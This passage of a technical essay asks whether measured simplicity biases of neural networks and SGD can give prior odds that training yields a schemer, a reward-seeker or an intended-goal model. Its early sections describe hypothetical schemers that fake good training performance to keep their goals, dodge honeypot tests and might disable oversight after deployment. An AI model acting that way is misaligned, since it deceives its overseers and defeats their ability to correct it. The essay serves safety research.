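# From measured inductive biases of neural networks to prior probabilities over learned goals

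## What is measured and what is to be predicted

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets from data. Usually a great many settings of the weights fit the data equally well but give different outputs for inputs not in the data, so the data alone do not determine what the trained network will do. Its behaviour also depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to favour some input-output rules over others. Since about 2018 researchers have measured this tendency directly, mostly on networks small enough to sample exhaustively or nearly so.

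People who study AI safety face a similar problem. Two models may behave alike throughout training while pursuing different goals. One does the work its developers asked for because that work is its goal, while the other does it because a good record keeps it in service until it can pursue something else. Can we use the measured facts about neural networks to predict which model is more likely to result from training?

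### Weights, functions and priors

The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights. At each step it runs the network on a few examples, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Two settings of the weights compute the same function if they give the same output for every input. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) introduced the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. The map is many-to-one and very uneven, with some functions filling large regions of the space of weights and others filling very small ones.

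A small example shows the unevenness. A function with three binary inputs and one binary output is a table of 2³ = 8 rows, one for each combination of inputs, with a 0 or a 1 in each row. There are 2⁸ = 256 such tables. The smallest network with these inputs and this output has three weights, one per input, and outputs 1 if the weights of the inputs that equal 1 add up to more than zero. If we draw the three weights independently at random from one distribution that is symmetric around zero, the function prior P(f) is the probability that the network computes a particular table f.

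The table with 0 in every row comes up whenever all three weights are negative, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. That is 32 times the 1/256 it would have if the draw made all tables equally likely. The table with a single 1, in the row where only the first input is on, needs a positive first weight, two negative ones, and a first weight smaller in size than either of the others. The signs have probability 1/8 and the size condition has probability 1/3, so this table has probability 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24.

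*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proved that, for networks of this type with n inputs, the number of rows with output 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Few tables have almost no 1s and many have about half 1s, so on average a lopsided table gets more probability than a balanced one. The small network cannot compute every table. If each of two inputs turns the output on by itself, the two together must do so as well, which rules out "exactly one of the two is on". Larger networks can compute all 256 tables.

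Next come the data. Suppose the training set consists of the four rows in which the first input is 0, and the correct output in all four is 0. Sixteen of the 256 tables agree with these rows. The probability of a function after the data are in is its posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

Here S is the training set. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) points out that the rule simplifies when training reaches zero error. P(S | f) is then 1 for functions that fit every example and 0 for the rest, and P(S) is the same for all functions. The functions that fit therefore differ in posterior probability only because their prior probabilities differ.

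In the example, the posterior comes from drawing weights repeatedly and keeping only the draws that fit the four rows. Sixteen tables fit those rows, and the small network can compute six of them. The all-zero table has half of the posterior probability, and the table with a 1 only where the first input alone is on has a sixth. The ratio of these probabilities is three to one, the same as before any data.

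If the first input is read as a sign that training is over, the example has the same structure as the problem about goals. Six functions behave identically in training. When the sign appears, one of them keeps giving the same outputs as before, while the other five change their output in at least one row. The unchanged function is at least three times as probable as any one of the others, but those five together are as probable as it is, with half of the posterior. Which kind of function is likely to be learned therefore depends on how many functions of each kind there are, as well as on how strongly one function is preferred over another.

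Researchers usually describe the favoured functions as simple, and they measure simplicity by length of description. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a table is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. K is not very useful for a table of eight rows, because the choice of programming language would affect it more than the differences between tables would. With seven inputs, a table has 128 rows. A very short program can print 128 zeros, while a typical random table has no description much shorter than the table itself. No algorithm can compute K in general, so experiments use stand-ins such as Lempel-Ziv compression, which measures a string's complexity by the number of new patterns found while reading through it.

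If each extra bit of description halves a function's probability, a function that needs ten more bits than another is 1,024 times less probable. Experiments must determine how steeply probability falls in actual networks, and the measured values span many orders of magnitude.

### Three models with one training record

Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, supplied most of the vocabulary for comparing goals. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the example of a model rewarded in training for collecting gold coins. Three quite different models could do well in this training.

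- An **intended-goal model** collects coins because coins are its goal. Carlsmith's term is "training saint".
- A **reward-seeker** has the reward itself as its goal, within the stretch of activity that training scores (the "episode"). It collects coins because coins bring reward.
- A **schemer** has some goal that reaches beyond the episode, and it could be almost any goal. It understands that it is in training, and it collects coins because a good score will help it, or other AI systems, to gain power later. In the most discussed version, the good score keeps training from altering its goal.

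Carlsmith also gives workplace versions. One engineer just wants to make good widgets, and another wants good performance reviews. The schemer corresponds to an employee who would rather compose music. The employer has attached a machine that keeps adjusting this employee's brain to improve the widgets, so the employee makes excellent widgets in the hope that the machine won't change their love of music.

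These three kinds are not the only possibilities. If coins were the only gold objects in training, a model might have learned to go after gold things in general, and it would be neither scheming nor seeking reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds "kludges", bundles of narrower motivations that together earn high reward. Real models may also mix several of these. Most of the argument about probabilities is still about the three pure cases.

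SGD changes weights in response to outputs and errors. If three models would produce the same output, SGD has no basis for selecting one over another, and neither does a developer who reads the training record. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes a general version of this point. If an evaluator runs a finite set of tests and sees only behaviour, and the model's behaviour may depend on signs that it is being tested, then a clean result shows that the model belongs to a class of models that comply under those conditions, but not which member of the class it is. This conclusion rests on explicit assumptions about how varied the possible models are, and tests can still catch bad behaviour within their range.

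The assumption that models with different goals behave identically in training is also an idealisation. Suppose a coding model earns reward for passing automated tests, and some of the tests are wrong. A model that does what its developers meant will fail those tests, while a reward-seeker or a schemer will pass them, so training selects against the intended goal. Training can select against schemers too. Carlsmith notes that this happens to any long-range goal that leads a model to give up immediate reward before it understands that it is in training. The training data therefore partly determine which goal is learned, and the prior is needed to distinguish between the goals that the data leave open.

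Tests outside ordinary training are better at exposing reward-seekers than schemers. Developers can put a model in a situation where openly misbehaving earns high reward. A reward-seeker should misbehave, but a schemer may well decline because it stands to gain more later by staying undetected. The difference between them matters after deployment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes a deployed schemer that might disable oversight or steer the training of its successors, actions that a wish to score well on the current task would not ordinarily motivate.

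### From random weights to odds between goals

Behaviour in training cannot distinguish between such models, so the obvious place to look is the prior. Arguing from measured inductive bias to odds between goals requires five steps.

1. *Random weights favour some functions.* This is the claim about P(f), and researchers test it by drawing many sets of weights and counting which functions come up.
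2. *Training preserves that preference.* SGD does not draw weights at random until some fit. It follows a path downhill from one starting point, and the functions it reaches might have quite different probabilities from those in the Bayesian calculation.
3. *The preference holds for large pretrained models.* A language model begins the training that is meant to shape its goals with weights that already hold what it learned from an enormous body of text. Those weights are nothing like a random draw.
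4. *Functions can be sorted by goal.* Someone must be able to say, at least in principle, which functions belong to schemers, which to reward-seekers and which to intended-goal models.
5. *The sums give odds.* Add up the posterior probability of all the functions in each group and divide one total by the other.

For two groups of functions A and B, the last step is

odds of A against B = Σ P(f | S) over f in A ÷ Σ P(f | S) over f in B

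These steps are easy with eight rows and three weights. The prior is exact, redrawing weights until they fit stands in for training, there is no pretraining, and we can sort the functions by looking at four rows. For a language model, nobody can write the table down, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a goal is a fact about the table or about the mechanism that produces it. A failure at any one step is enough to invalidate the result. For example, even a perfect measurement of P(f) would give no odds between goals if nobody could say which functions go with which goal.

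Existing work already uses informal priors over goals. *The behavioral selection model* combines how strongly training selects for a motivation with an "implicit prior" that covers everything else. This prior includes the simplicity of a goal, the number of goals that would lead to scheming, and the extra time a model spends reasoning from a distant goal to the task at hand. These considerations favour different motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, whereas the number of possible goals favours schemers. How much weight each consideration should get is currently a matter of judgement, which the five steps would replace with measurement.

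### Why anyone wants a number

Anyone judging whether a particular model is a schemer will mostly rely on test results, which only change an existing probability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a model lacks the abilities it would need to scheme. The reviewers asked whether each body of evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found that the stealth tests only weakly supported the claim that the model was less stealthy than a top human in conditions that matter for deployment.

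The same comparison applies to goals. If a schemer would pass a test about as often as an honest model, passing provides little evidence of honesty, and the assessor's estimate stays close to the prior.

Developers' risk reports show why prior probabilities over learned goals are needed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* in February 2026 that sets out prior expectations, based on earlier models and training incentives, before the alignment assessment. The company's August report also relies on such expectations. According to the outline in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic judges severe and pervasive hidden misalignment very unlikely, partly because earlier models with similar training had not shown any. That inference depends on the claim that those models could not have hidden it.

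Two published estimates show how widely starting probabilities for scheming can differ. Carlsmith put the chance at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human-level, coherently goal-directed and aware of its situation, and that developers have trained by standard methods on varied, long-running, real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less". They reject the inference that a kind of goal is more likely because there are more goals of that kind. Some of the gap may arise because Carlsmith assumes a model with goals and situational awareness, while Belrose and Pope attach no such conditions.

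Neither figure comes from a calculation. Carlsmith says so ("I'm just pulling a number from my gut") and expresses interest in seeing a quantitative model.

Suppose honest models always pass a test and schemers pass it half the time. After one pass, an assessor who started with a 25% probability that the model is a schemer is at about 14%, and one who started at 0.1% is at 0.05%. They have seen the same evidence but would still make very different decisions about deployment. Their starting odds differ by a factor of about 333, or a little over eight bits. If all five steps held, and each bit of description halved a function's probability, a difference in description length of about one typed character would account for the gap between their starting odds.

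## How often random networks compute simple functions

The comparison of two starting estimates for scheming relied on the rule that each extra bit of description halves a function's probability. This rule comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it. Neural networks don't have to follow the rule. In measurements, small networks of the usual design roughly follow it, but some other designs do not.

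### A ceiling on probability

Mingard and colleagues trace the rule to a theorem that Leonid Levin published in 1974. Imagine feeding coin flips, read as a program, to a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. A given program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), because every flip has to match. The shortest program that prints a string x therefore contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the probability of x. Levin proved that the longer programs for x raise the total by no more than a constant factor:

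2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

Here c depends on the machine but not on x.

A neural network is a much more limited device than a universal machine. Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis derived a weaker result in 2018 for ordinary input-output maps, and Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to the parameter-function map:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

K̃(f) is a computable approximation of Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network and on the approximation, but they are the same for every function, so all points on a plot of log probability against complexity should fall below one straight line. According to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, researchers can fit the constants with little sampling and often predict them with none. The paper lists RNA shapes and models of financial time series among the other systems that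 show the pattern.

The bound follows from a coding argument. Someone who knows a network's architecture and the distribution of its weights could in principle work out P(f) for every function and give each one a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions, as Morse code does for common letters. A function with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million, would get a codeword of about 20 bits. A description of the architecture and weight distribution, plus those 20 bits, is enough to print the function's table, so K(f) is at most about 20 bits plus the length of that description. A function with a K(f) of 100 bits therefore cannot have a probability as high as 2^(−20) unless the description takes at least about 80 bits.

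For the bound to be useful, the recipe must be short compared with a typical output. Networks easily meet this condition when the table is large. The recipe amounts to "read the list of weights, put them in place, compute the output for every row", and its length grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of inputs, while the table has 2ⁿ rows. Dingle and colleagues also require that there be many functions, that the settings of the weights far outnumber them, and that the map be nonlinear. Finally, the map must not mostly produce outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look random to any practical compressor. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this last condition the least understood. Mingard and colleagues (2019) add that the bound has been rigorously proved only for true Kolmogorov complexity, at large values of K, and that theory does not yet fully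 explain why it works so well with computable substitutes on small systems.

Even when its conditions hold, the bound gives no reason to expect a network to prefer some functions over others. If a network computed all 2^128 tables with 128 rows equally often, each would have probability 2^(−128), which the bound allows. The bound implies only that any strong preference must be for functions with short descriptions.

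The bound is also only an upper limit, and a simple function's probability can be far below it. Mingard and colleagues give the example of a five-input function whose 32 outputs are the pattern 1001 repeated eight times, so the output is 1 when the last two inputs are equal. The function has a short description, but the 2023 preprint reports that it never came up in 10^8 random draws. Theory suggests that such exceptions have little total probability, because they come from unusually simple settings of the weights, which are rare.

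### Is the bound empty?

The codeword argument works for any distribution with a short recipe, since whatever comes up often gets a short codeword. The bound may therefore be close to a tautology. If "short description" meant only "short codeword in the network's own code", then "networks favour simple functions" would mean that networks favour the functions they favour. Carlsmith calls the notion to avoid "trivial simplicity", on which a hypothesis counts as simple merely because its prior probability is high. In a town of a thousand equally likely suspects, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Occam's razor is the different and more interesting claim that hypotheses that are simple by some independent standard are more probable.

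Suppose a network with seven binary inputs gets a final step that reverses the output in a fixed, randomly chosen set of rows of its truth table. The new distribution over functions is exactly as uneven as the old one, and its most common functions are just as easy to encode for anyone who knows the set. But a random-looking table is now as common as the all-zero table used to be. Listing the set takes about 128 bits, as many as the most complex table needs, so the upper bound on a function's probability becomes too loose to rule anything out. The bound is therefore informative only because the description of a real network includes no such list.

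Another, empirical reply is that complexity measures defined without reference to the network show the same pattern. Lempel-Ziv complexity is computed only from the string of outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues also counted the operations in a minimised Boolean formula for each function, and measured how often the output changes when one or two input bits change. Probability fell as complexity rose on each of these measures, which would not happen with the modified network.

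The choice of language remains a difficulty. Any universal machine can imitate any other given the right prefix, so their complexity measures differ by at most a constant, but Carlsmith says it is unclear when such constants matter. They easily could for a table of 128 bits. Even the Lempel-Ziv value depends on the order of the table's rows (the experiments use numerical order). The agreement between measures is good evidence that these choices matter little for small Boolean functions. As of 2023, Mingard and colleagues knew of no similar comparison for the popular image datasets.

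### Counting functions in a small network

To estimate P(f) by counting, researchers need a network small enough that the same functions come up repeatedly. Valle Pérez and colleagues used one with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, one binary output and about 2,000 adjustable numbers. Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which passes on a positive signal unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. There are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions, and a check showed that the network could compute almost all of them.

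They drew up to 10^10 settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some came up again and again. Ranked from most to least common, the functions followed Zipf's law, the pattern in which the second item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on:

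P(r) = 1 / (ln(2^128) × r) ≈ 1 / (88.7 × r)

Here r is the rank. The formula has no adjustable parameters, because the number of possible functions determines its constant. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest about 3 × 10^(−41), a range of roughly 39 orders of magnitude.

Most of that range is extrapolated. Ten billion draws can reveal probabilities down to about 10^(−10), and on this curve only the first hundred million or so functions by rank are likely to appear even once. The functions below that rank hold almost four-fifths of the total probability, so a typical random draw lands on a function whose individual frequency nobody has measured. If a function appears only once in a sample, its estimated probability may be far too high. Valle Pérez and colleagues removed such functions from their plots of probability against complexity, which used 10^8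 draws.

In those plots, every function with high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Changing the weight distribution, from Gaussian to uniform or from narrow to wide, made very little difference. The Zipf formula contains no term for the size of the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues infer that once a network is large enough to compute every function, adding more weights should barely change P(f). If that is right, results from networks with 2,000 weights are somewhat relevant to much larger networks with the same inputs.

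For networks that process images, they took 1,000 pictures from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images. They drew 250 settings of the weights and recorded how each resulting network labelled the pictures. There are 2^1000 ways to split 1,000 pictures into two classes, too many to estimate a labelling's probability by counting how often it comes up. They instead estimated each probability from a Gaussian process, which gives the exact distribution of outputs for an infinitely wide network. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, roughly the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label.

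Labellings with a lower ratio had higher estimated probability. To check the Gaussian process, the researchers counted labellings of ten handwritten digits over 10^7 draws from a different, fully connected network, and the counts agreed closely with the formula. The CIFAR10 result is weaker evidence than the Boolean one because its probabilities depend on an approximation that nobody could check by counting at that size.

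### What mathematicians have proved

The bound constrains the direction of a bias but assumes that one exists. Showing that it exists requires analysing a particular network. The 2019 paper by Mingard and colleagues does this for networks like the three-weight example, with one weight per input and no hidden layer. The result that every number of 1s from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 is equally likely comes from this paper.

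In their proof, Mingard and colleagues draw the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. Suppose there are three inputs and the sizes are 1, 2 and 4. If all three weights are positive, every input except 000 gives a sum above zero, so the table has seven 1s. Making the smallest weight negative leaves six. The eight combinations of signs give each count from 0 to 7 exactly once. Mingard and colleagues prove that the same holds for any sizes and any number of inputs. If the distribution of weights is symmetric, all combinations of signs are equally likely, so all the counts are too.

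With seven inputs, each possible count of 1s has probability 1/128. Only the all-zero table has no 1s, so its probability is 1/128. This network can compute seven tables with a single 1, and their combined probability is also 1/128, an average of 1/896 each. Mingard and colleagues describe a table of mostly 0s or mostly 1s as having low entropy, where entropy depends only on the proportion of 1s and is highest at one half.

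The same paper also proves that, for infinitely wide layers and any distribution of inputs, adding ReLU layers makes the bias towards low entropy steadily stronger. Preliminary experiments on image data and convolutional networks were consistent with this result.

Low entropy is a crude form of simplicity. The table 0101…, in which the output copies the last input, has a very short description but the highest possible entropy, because it has as many 1s as 0s. Random networks also seem to favor simpler tables among those with the same number of 1s, though the evidence for this is experimental rather than a proof. They produced 0101… much more often than the average table with 64 ones out of 128, and within several groups of tables with the same number of 1s, probability fell as Lempel-Ziv complexity rose. This preference was weaker when the weights were drawn from a uniform distribution than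 from a Gaussian one, whereas the theorem about the number of 1s holds for both.

So there is a proof that small networks prefer lopsided tables, and only measurements to support a general preference for short descriptions.

### Many complex functions, each improbable

A strong preference for individual simple functions does not mean that a random network usually computes a simple function. There are too few of them. The number of tables with complexity K grows as about 2^K, since each extra bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs. If the probability of each table falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel:

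P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−K) = constant

P(K) is the total probability of all functions with complexity K. There are about a million functions at 20 bits and about 10^30 at 100 bits. A particular 20-bit function is 2^80 (about 10^24) times likelier than a particular 100-bit one, but there are about 10^24 times as many 100-bit functions, so the two groups have the same total probability.

Zipf's law gives the same answer. If rank follows complexity, the functions ranked from 2^K to 2^(K+1) are those that need about K bits. The function ranked r has probability 1/(88.7 × r), and these probabilities sum to 1/128 over that range whatever K is, so all 128 levels of complexity are equally likely.

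Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, directly measured P(K), the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K, using 10^8 draws from a network with seven inputs and ten hidden layers. At the ordinary weight scale, P(K) was nearly flat, so before any training data arrive, a random network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another. The complexity of the learned function then depends on the data. A learner with this prior can learn a simple rule when the data follow one and still has some ability to learn complex rules.

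The balance is delicate. Suppose the probability of each function falls as 2^(−αK). The total at level K then varies as 2^((1−α)K), and a small change in the slope α has large effects over 80 bits:

| Slope α | Advantage of one 20-bit function over one 100-bit function | Which group has more total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 × 10^26 | the 20-bit group, 256 to 1 |
| 1.0 | 10^24 | neither |
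| 0.9 | 5 × 10^21 | the 100-bit group, 256 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 10^12 | the 100-bit group, 10^12 to 1 |

In all four rows, the network is much more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one. Estimating the odds between the two groups of functions requires an accurate value for the slope.

The measurements cannot establish that the slope is exactly 1. Lempel-Ziv complexity is not calibrated in bits of program length, and Mingard and colleagues note that it stretches the scale at the complex end. Their 2023 preprint described the bias as strong enough to counteract the growth in the number of functions, while the abstract of the journal version says the bias "exactly" counteracts that growth. The experiment supports a nearly flat distribution over complexity, on this measure and for these networks.

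The prior also affects how likely random weights are to fit a training set. This probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the functions that agree with the data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that when the target is simple, the sum can be large enough for random draws to find a perfect fit after few tries. Whether SGD reaches functions in the same proportions as random drawing is a separate empirical question.

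### A network with too little bias

Most networks in common use have a similar bias towards simple functions, so it is hard to tell whether the bias makes them generalise. To vary the bias, Mingard and colleagues replaced ReLU units with tanh units, which map any input to a value between −1 and 1, and varied the weight scale (the standard deviation of the distribution from which they drew the weights). At scale 1, the tanh network had almost the same prior as a ReLU network. As the scale rose to 8, the bias weakened.

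The bias toward simple functions was still strong at scale 8. The average probability of a function is 2^(−128), about 3 × 10^(−39), and the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more likely than that. Even so, each had a probability of only about 3 × 10^(−14). On the Zipf curve for ReLU networks, the most common function is about 4 × 10^36 times more likely than average, a bias eleven or twelve orders of magnitude stronger. The weaker bias at scale 8 was not enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions, so nearly all random draws gave complex ones.

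The researchers then used a variant of SGD to train networks at both scales on 64 of the 128 rows until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test rows. When the target function was simple, the networks at scale 1 did well and those at scale 8 did much worse. The networks at scale 1 typically learned functions simpler than the target, while those at scale 8 learned more complex ones. When the target was very complex, networks at both scales did badly.

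In another test, with 100 training rows and 10^4 samples, the network at scale 8 produced only solutions with Lempel-Ziv complexity above about 70, while the one at scale 1 produced only solutions below about 70. Training with SGD on the data did not overcome the difference in the priors.

The pattern was similar on standard image datasets. With tanh networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR10, a larger weight scale led to more errors on new images. It also raised the prior probability of complex labellings on MNIST, with complexity measured by the critical sample ratio. The networks were too large for the full Bayesian calculation done for Boolean functions, so the explanation in terms of priors rests partly on analogy with the Boolean case.

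This experiment is the best evidence that the prior matters, because it changes the prior while keeping the tables, the training rows and the layout of the network the same. But changing the weight scale also changes where training starts and how signals pass through the layers, so the prior is not the only thing that differs. The researchers also had no way to strengthen the bias, so they could not test what happens when a network favours simple functions much more strongly than usual.

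### Activation functions, depth and weight scale

Large weights destroy a tanh network's preference for simple functions because they make its output sensitive to small changes in the input. When the weights are small, each layer brings the signals from two inputs that differ in one bit closer together, and after many layers the network responds to both in the same way. Large weights drive the signals apart, until a one-bit change affects the output as much as a completely new input would. Physicists call these the ordered and chaotic regimes. In their preprint, Mingard and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which width, depth and weight scale all go to infinity. The outputs for different inputs become independent coin flips, so every function is equally likely. The complexity bound allows this uniform prior, and a real family of networks approaches it in the limit.

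ReLU networks do not enter a chaotic regime in the same way, and their bias barely changes with weight scale. This explains why the 2018 experiments found so little effect from the choice of distribution, a result that reflects their use of ReLU more than a general property of neural networks.

The effect of depth depends on the network's design. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared ReLU networks with zero, one, two, five and eight hidden layers. Going from zero to two layers added more complex functions, most likely because the smallest networks cannot compute them. Beyond two layers, extra depth shifted probability towards simpler functions, in line with the 2019 proof for infinitely wide layers. In a tanh network with large weights, extra depth has the opposite effect and moves the network further into the chaotic regime.

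Damien Teney and colleagues generalised these findings in *Neural Redshift* (2024). They measured the complexity of the functions computed by untrained networks with many combinations of components, using several measures, including how much high-frequency variation the functions contain. Even plain networks had a strongly uneven prior over functions, but whether it favoured simple or complex ones depended on the components. ReLU units, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the signals at each layer) all favoured simple functions. Other choices biased networks toward functions of medium or high complexity. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, inherited the biases of their components. Teney and colleagues concluded that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias.

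This is compatible with the complexity bound, which only rules out a high probability for any individual complex function. A network can still produce complex functions most of the time, as the tanh network at scale 8 does, by spreading its probability over an enormous number of them.

The sequel, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), examines whether the usual bias is the best one. Teney and colleagues used an outer round of training to choose the shape of the activation function for each task. For image classification, this produced shapes very close to ReLU and its smooth relatives. For tabular data, some regression problems and small algorithmic tasks, it produced activation functions that did better than ReLU by giving the network a prior with more weight on complex functions. Designers can therefore choose the bias to some extent, and engineers have presumably been doing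 so without measuring it, by keeping the components that worked.

Anyone reasoning from inductive bias to what a model has learned therefore needs measurements of the slope, and even the direction, of the bias in the architecture in question.

### Random transformers

The early experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks. Work on transformers has mostly measured a different kind of simplicity, low sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) recounts that, by 2023, experiments had shown that transformers learn functions with lower average sensitivity than those learned by LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences.

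Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) later proved a result about random weights in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They considered transformers that read a string of N bits and answer yes or no. For almost all settings of the weights, flipping one bit of a typical long string cannot change a clear yes into a clear no. Transformers combine information from different positions through attention, which takes a weighted average over the whole string. Flipping one bit of a long string therefore moves the result by only about 1/N. Layer normalisation can magnify this change because it divides the signals by their spread, which may be close to zero. But the spread is that small in only a very small part of the parameter space.

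The theorem makes this precise. In a transformer with L layers and signals of dimension D, with probability 1 over random weights, at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of length N have sensitivity zero, once N is large enough. A function picked uniformly at random has, on average, one such string. Any function with too few insensitive strings fills no volume at all in the parameter space in the limit of long inputs.

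Parity, which is 1 when the number of 1s is even, is the standard example. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so no string is insensitive. The theorem also excludes the function that copies the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the output, yet transformers easily learn this function at moderate lengths. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and explain that their result is asymptotic and may take effect only at lengths greater than any used in practice.

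A rough calculation supports them. With six layers and dimension 512, the size of the original 2017 transformer, the formula guarantees about N^37.6 insensitive strings. There are only 2^N strings of length N, and 2^N does not overtake N^37.6 until N is above 300, so the guarantee cannot apply to shorter strings.

Kövér and colleagues' measurements are more directly useful. They drew random transformers of varied sizes and settings, using four standard schemes for setting the initial weights, and in every case most strings had sensitivity at or near zero. The skew was stronger than the theorem requires. It persisted after training, and networks trained on parity never reached the right pattern of sensitivity. Networks did learn majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are 1. Majority has exponentially many insensitive strings, because flipping one bit changes the output only when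 the numbers of 1s and 0s are nearly equal. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority fills a positive volume of parameter space but have not proved it.

Parity also shows that the independent measures of simplicity can disagree. A one-line program can compute parity, so its Kolmogorov complexity is about as low as a function's can be, but its sensitivity is as high as possible. Sensitivity is the better predictor of how often random transformers compute it. The repeated pattern 1001, which never came up in 10^8 draws from a fully connected network, is also a parity function, on two of the five inputs. Description length predicts probability well for most small Boolean functions but badly for parity functions, even though a person would call them simple.

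Later work on trained transformers has found that the preference can hurt learning. *Trapped by simplicity* studies how networks learn Boolean functions from data in which some input bits are wrong. LSTMs generally failed to learn the functions, while transformers learned some but not others. The paper attributes the transformers' failures to their preference for low sensitivity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) follows up with noisy parity over k of the input bits. It compares transformers with plain fully connected networks under identical conditions, varying the amount of data and training.

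## Whether training follows the random-network prior

Training preserves some features of the prior. Transformers still favour low-sensitivity functions after training, and tanh networks that start from large weights learn complex functions. Estimating the odds between functions from the prior requires a closer match. If random weights compute one function a thousand times as often as another, and both fit the data, SGD would also have to end at the first about a thousand times as often.

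### Two probabilities for one function

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares two probabilities. The Bayesian posterior from the three-weight example, P_B(f | S), is the probability that random weights compute f, given that they fit the training set S. The optimiser probability, P_SGD(f | S), is the probability that SGD ends at f if it starts from random weights and stops once it makes no errors on S.

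P_B depends on how much of weight space computes f. P_SGD depends on how many starting points lead to f, which Mingard and colleagues call the function's basin of attraction. These sizes can differ, because a small region of weight space can have a large basin. If they match, the architecture's prior determines which function training produces. Otherwise, SGD has a bias of its own, and measuring P(f) alone will give the wrong probability of training producing f.

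### A million trained networks

Nobody can measure either probability over all possible images, so Mingard and colleagues identified each function by the labels it gave to a small test set, usually 100 images. They reduced each task to two classes, such as even and odd digits in MNIST, so a 100-image test set leaves 2^100 (about 10^30) possible functions that fit the training set. For each setting, they trained between 10^4 and 10^6 networks from fresh random weights, stopped each one as soon as it completed a pass through the data with no training errors, and counted how often each labelling occurred.

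Random weights almost never fit 10,000 training images, so redrawing them until they did was impractical. The researchers instead estimated the Bayesian probabilities with a Gaussian process, the infinite-width approximation that Valle Pérez and colleagues had used for CIFAR10. When the training loss was squared error, they could sample directly from the Gaussian process's posterior. Cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classification, required a second approximation and gave rougher estimates.

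The main experiment compared a million SGD runs on a fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, to a million draws from the Gaussian process. The same few tens of labellings held 90% of the probability under both methods, and each labelling's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples held 99.96% of the probability under the Gaussian process and 97.70% under SGD. Average test error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD.

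Only about one labelling in 10^25 makes three or fewer errors on 100 images, so both methods chose from a tiny fraction of the possible labellings. Some of the overlap follows from both being accurate. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates for single images predicted the probability of a whole labelling quite well. The close match across hundreds of labellings therefore mostly reflects the same images being hard for both methods. Different images could have been hard for SGD, so the match is still informative, but the 913 points on the plot are not separate confirmations.

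The correlation also held for four common variants of SGD, and for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), an LSTM on film reviews and a small network on ionosphere measurements. Changing the architecture shifted both probabilities in the same direction. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image, made the most accurate labelling more probable under both methods and reduced test error from 2.25% to 1.96%.

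The neural tangent kernel is a theory of gradient descent itself, for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, yet the labellings it produced covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability. A model of random sampling, which involves no training, predicted SGD's results better. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the kernel did worse because it assumes infinitely small steps, but they had not established this.

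### Differences that the optimiser makes

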